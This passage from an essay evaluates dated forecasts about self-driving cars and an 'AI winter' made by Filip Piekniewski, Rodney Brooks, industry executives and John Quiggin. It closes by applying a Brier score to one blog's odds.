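Seven months after Musk promised a million fully autonomous Teslas for 2020, Piekniewski correctly predicted that there would be "exactly zero." Brooks reports that in December 2025 Tesla seemed to be testing cars in Austin with nobody on board, but an employee still rode in those carrying customers.

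His prediction that nothing would be "really usable" by 2025 is harder to score. It comes straight after the sentence about Tesla, and it was true of Tesla. But he then wrote about self-driving cars in general, which he thought would remain a pipe dream for decades without a scientific breakthrough. He made an exception only for slow services in small areas, such as a university campus. Waymo's cars drive at normal speeds through the centres of large cities, so the exception does not cover them.

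Piekniewski would have a weak case if he replied that the breakthrough had happened. Waymo was already carrying passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles before it described its foundation model for driving, and that model was built from deep learning, whereas he had been asking for something different in kind.

By mid-2019, a year after his best-known essay, Piekniewski had not changed his mind and wrote that the AI bubble was bursting. In May 2021 he conceded that the collapse had taken longer than he expected, but he was "still pretty convinced" it would come. He had some evidence, including Krafcik's recent departure from Waymo, Lyft's sale of its self-driving unit, and a public retreat by Andrew Ng, who in 2017 had promoted a program that seemed to beat doctors at finding pneumonia on X-rays. Piekniewski also cited a study in which deep networks learned to tell "same" from "different"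 only when the test pictures closely resembled the training ones.

He thought Waymo could not expand because its cars needed precise maps, good weather, clean sensors and a great deal of maintenance. This was a fair description of the cars, and Waymo still relies on maps and support staff. But he wrongly assumed that a company could not pay for all that in a big city, and Waymo added San Francisco the following year.

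Piekniewski's remark that Uber and Lyft drivers were "here to stay" has held up better. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber's app may send riders either a Waymo or a human driver. He expected cashiers to disappear before drivers but gave no date. He worked for Accel Robotics, which was trying to replace cashiers.

Piekniewski was still a sceptic years later. He opened *The Church of AGI* (Piekniewski, 2023) with his own loss of religious faith. In *Singularity missed* (Piekniewski, 2024), he checked a famous chart in which the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match an insect's brain in 2001, and judged it to be at least 23 years off. This was a reasonable test, and it was possible because Kurzweil had named a price, a capability and a year, though Piekniewski had given no such details in his own forecast of a winter.

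### Brooks on cars

Brooks has a better record on cars than almost anyone else who made dated predictions, partly because he made "no earlier than" predictions, which fail only if the event happens before the stated date. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent. He scores the prediction as correct, although he now thinks the date was probably "wildly optimistic".

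Such predictions were still informative in 2018, when executives were promising the same things for 2020. But a reader who took Brooks's dates as his best guesses would have found some too early and others too late. He expected cities to start reserving lanes and whole districts for driverless cars, so that the cars would not have to deal with human drivers. Companies sent their cars into ordinary traffic instead, and he has admitted he was too optimistic about the lanes.

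The taxi prediction for 2032 is his clearest miss. It described a service in a major city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even if only in a restricted area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years earlier than he had predicted. He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it wrong. The category is for achievements that look like the predicted one but are not what companies had promised. His reasons were that Waymo's cars get help from remote staff, and that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

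In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) made the first reason, remote help, hard to maintain. That July he decided to judge his 50-city prediction early, and said he would count services with remote help towards the 50. This was generous, since it made the prediction easier to disprove. But if such services count as driverless taxis in 50 cities, they should also count in one. Only the complaint about the stops remains. It is valid but minor, because the prediction allowed for a restricted area.

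He will very probably be right about the 50 cities. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and did not expect it to grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo reached 15 by late October 2026, but it would still have to open in 35 more before 2028.

His definition of "driverless" also changed as news came out. Brooks (2023) described three rides he took with Cruise in San Francisco in one evening, on what he then called a "truly driverless taxi service". A year later, after Cruise disclosed how often people intervened, he wrote in capitals that it was not driverless. He had good reason to change his mind, because the company had kept the facts from him. One of his dates also changed. In his 2021 review, the first restricted taxi service comes no earlier than 2022, but in later reviews the year is 2021. This looks like a copying error. Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix in October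 2020, before either year, but he did not count it, again because of the remote staff.

Brooks was right to look at costs. He reported in January 2023 that Cruise was losing $5 million a day with about 32 cars, or roughly $156,000 per car, and judged it "decades away from profitability". GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis less than two years later.

In March 2025 he made new predictions for the period to 2036, including that only Waymo and Zoox would matter in the United States. That prediction has started badly. In July 2026 he was still writing that every Tesla taxi had a human driver in it or in a car close behind, but by October Tesla's cars were driving more than 400,000 miles a week in Austin without a monitor on board.

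### Brooks and the "next big thing"

Brooks's first three predictions about AI concerned what people would say about deep learning. He predicted that academics would grumble about its limits by 2017, that the technical press would report on those limits by 2018, and that by 2020 the popular press would carry stories that its era was over. He scores all three as correct. The first was hardly a prediction, since he published it in January 2018 and noted that academics were already grumbling.

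As evidence for the third forecast, that the press would announce the end of an era, Brooks cited The Economist's articles of June 2020. They said that people had oversold AI, but the lead article called a full winter unlikely, so the coverage fell well short of the forecast. A prediction about press coverage can also come true even when the coverage is mistaken. OpenAI had described GPT-3 about two weeks before those articles appeared.

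Brooks's most interesting prediction was that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers on it. He now says it was language models. ChatGPT made them famous in the winter of 2022 to 2023, and the paper that introduced the transformer had come out in June 2017. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the next big thing would be.

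Brooks was right if "beyond" means "after", because language models did replace image recognition and game-playing as the main topic of discussion. But if it means "other than", he was wrong, because language models are deep networks trained by backpropagation. Brooks himself describes them as built on the same kind of network, with many more layers.

He also used the stricter meaning before the outcome was known. In January 2022 he saw two or three candidates but noted that all of them came out of deep learning, so there was "still no completely new" big thing. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, his best guess was "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit symbols of older programs. Language models do not qualify by his 2022 standard, and the prediction stays open until the end of 2027.

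The best argument for Brooks's forecast is that ChatGPT was more than a plain network. He pointed out in 2023 that it had a lot of other machinery around it, and suggested that it might even count as neuro-symbolic. Companies have since added more, such as tools that let a model run code. But the sceptics of 2018 doubted that larger networks would bring much improvement, and the networks at the centre of these products got much better as they grew. Brooks predicted that something would replace deep learning, so his forecast should not get full marks for ChatGPT, which is deep learning's greatest success.

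When Brooks judged particular systems, he did much worse. In January 2021 he endorsed a comparison of GPT-3 to a ouija board, in which people see whatever they wish, and wrote that its random rants would keep it out of any serious product. His review did not mention how such models improved with size, or that GPT-3 could do arithmetic nobody had trained it to do, and a reader rightly asked in the comments why he had left these out.

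He was nearly as dismissive of AlphaFold 2. He called it real progress on protein folding but said it did not advance AI "at all". He also objected that some of its predictions were very poor and that nobody could tell which ones without knowing the real structure. The program's confidence scores largely address that problem.

In January 2023 he expected the novelty of language models to wear off once people tried to build large, dependable systems with them. A year later the Los Angeles Times quoted his advice to "get your thick coats now", because another AI winter might come soon. Corporate investment in AI rose by 26 per cent that year and by 130 per cent the next. The forecast was not strictly wrong, because he had written "may", but anyone who acted on it would have missed the largest boom in the field's history. By January 2026 he accepted that coding assistants had made real progress.

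His pessimistic forecasts about robots have been more accurate. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that no robot would be able to find its way around an ordinary cluttered home, even as a lab demonstration, before 2026. As of July 2026, he had not seen such a demonstration.

### The executives and Musk

Brooks has also tracked the 2017 predictions by executives that he listed on a slide. In January 2021 he counted twelve of the twenty-one as overdue. By January 2026 he counted eighteen of twenty as overdue and wrote that none had come true, even late.

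He is right about what companies promised to do themselves. Audi did not sell a fully autonomous A8 in 2017, and Ford had not built its fleet of cars without steering wheels by 2021. Musk has come closest to keeping such a promise, though late. He predicted a fully autonomous Tesla for 2018, and Tesla's Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026.

Some of the other forecasts on Brooks's slide deserve more credit. Richard Holman of GM expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and Mark Fields predicted in 2015 that fully autonomous cars would exist by then, though not necessarily from Ford. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020. If a Waymo counts as a self-driving car, both men were roughly right about the industry, though their own companies were late, and Brooks was wrong about 2032. If it doesn't count, every forecast on his slide failed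 and his own prediction still stands. It would be unfair for Brooks to judge the executives by one definition and himself by another, but he has mostly applied the strict one to both.

Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 failed under any definition. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee had agreed on Twitter to eat every such Tesla on the road at that point, and there were none. That December, Musk predicted that full autonomy would come in 2021. Meanwhile, according to emails that Piekniewski cited, Tesla was telling California's regulator that its software was only Level 2. Piekniewski linked Musk's April 2019 promise to the money Tesla raised the following month, and Brooks thought Musk's later predictions had lifted the share price. If they were right, Musk had little reason to become more careful.

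### Quiggin's mistake, and who was right about what

Few optimists later explained their errors. The economist John Quiggin did so in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (John Q, 2021), a post on the group blog Crooked Timber. He had written enthusiastically about the cars a few years earlier, and he called that enthusiasm "massively premature".

Quiggin gave three reasons for his mistake. He had long argued that computing was advancing quickly while transport was not, and when self-driving cars did well in desert trials, he overcorrected and decided that progress in computing had finally extended to transport, though the cars had solved only the easiest part of the problem. He also wanted the cars to succeed, because he was getting older and had never liked driving. Finally, he tended to defend his public positions stubbornly.

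One of his readers offered a fourth reason, arguing that machine learning's successes with text and images were weak evidence about driving because people had worked hard to find problems that suited it. Another reader thought the odds would improve substantially if cars could learn from huge amounts of unlabelled data, as GPT-3 had, but doubted that driving suited this approach. Waymo's researchers later trained planners on recordings that needed no human labels, and the method helped.

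Quiggin's first reason for his mistake, that he had generalized from progress in computing to cars, also applies in reverse to the sceptics. Piekniewski generalized from trouble with cars to computing. Unlike Piekniewski, Ng was badly wrong about cars but right about a winter. In 2016 he expected large numbers of self-driving cars by 2019, and in 2019 his newsletter argued that AI's revenue would protect it from a winter. The blog Bayesian Investor thought at the end of 2019 that robotaxis were close to taking off. The industry's worst slump came two or three years later, but the blog was right that spending on computing would grow.

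Brooks writes that people make mistakes like these because they confuse research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes in the economy, which all move at different speeds. His own predictions were mostly about deployment, which he had watched for decades, and they did well. In his opinion of GPT-3, he was judging what a new kind of program could become, and his experience of slow deployment was little help with that.

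### What dates and numbers made possible

A forecast with probabilities can get a more exact score than "right" or "wrong". The usual method, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the probability p of each possible outcome and what happened, where o is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others:

score = Σ (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Bayesian Investor's odds on a decline in AI were 10 per cent for a clear yes, 40 per cent for a clear no and 50 per cent for an ambiguous result. Investment in 2024 was more than twice that of 2019, so "clearly not" is the fairest reading:

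score = 0.10² + (0.40 − 1)² + 0.50² = 0.62

Giving each outcome a one-third chance would have scored 0.67, so the blog did only slightly better than guessing. Its general view was right but stated with too little confidence. Piekniewski's forecast of a zero chance of a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 gets a perfect score, though on a much easier question.

His forecast of a winter cannot be scored this way because he gave it neither a probability nor a threshold. The missing threshold matters because corporate investment had fallen 44 per cent by 2023. If he had defined a winter as a fall of 40 per cent, he could have declared one in early 2024, about a year after ChatGPT made language models famous. With a threshold of 50 per cent, he would have had to say that no winter had come.
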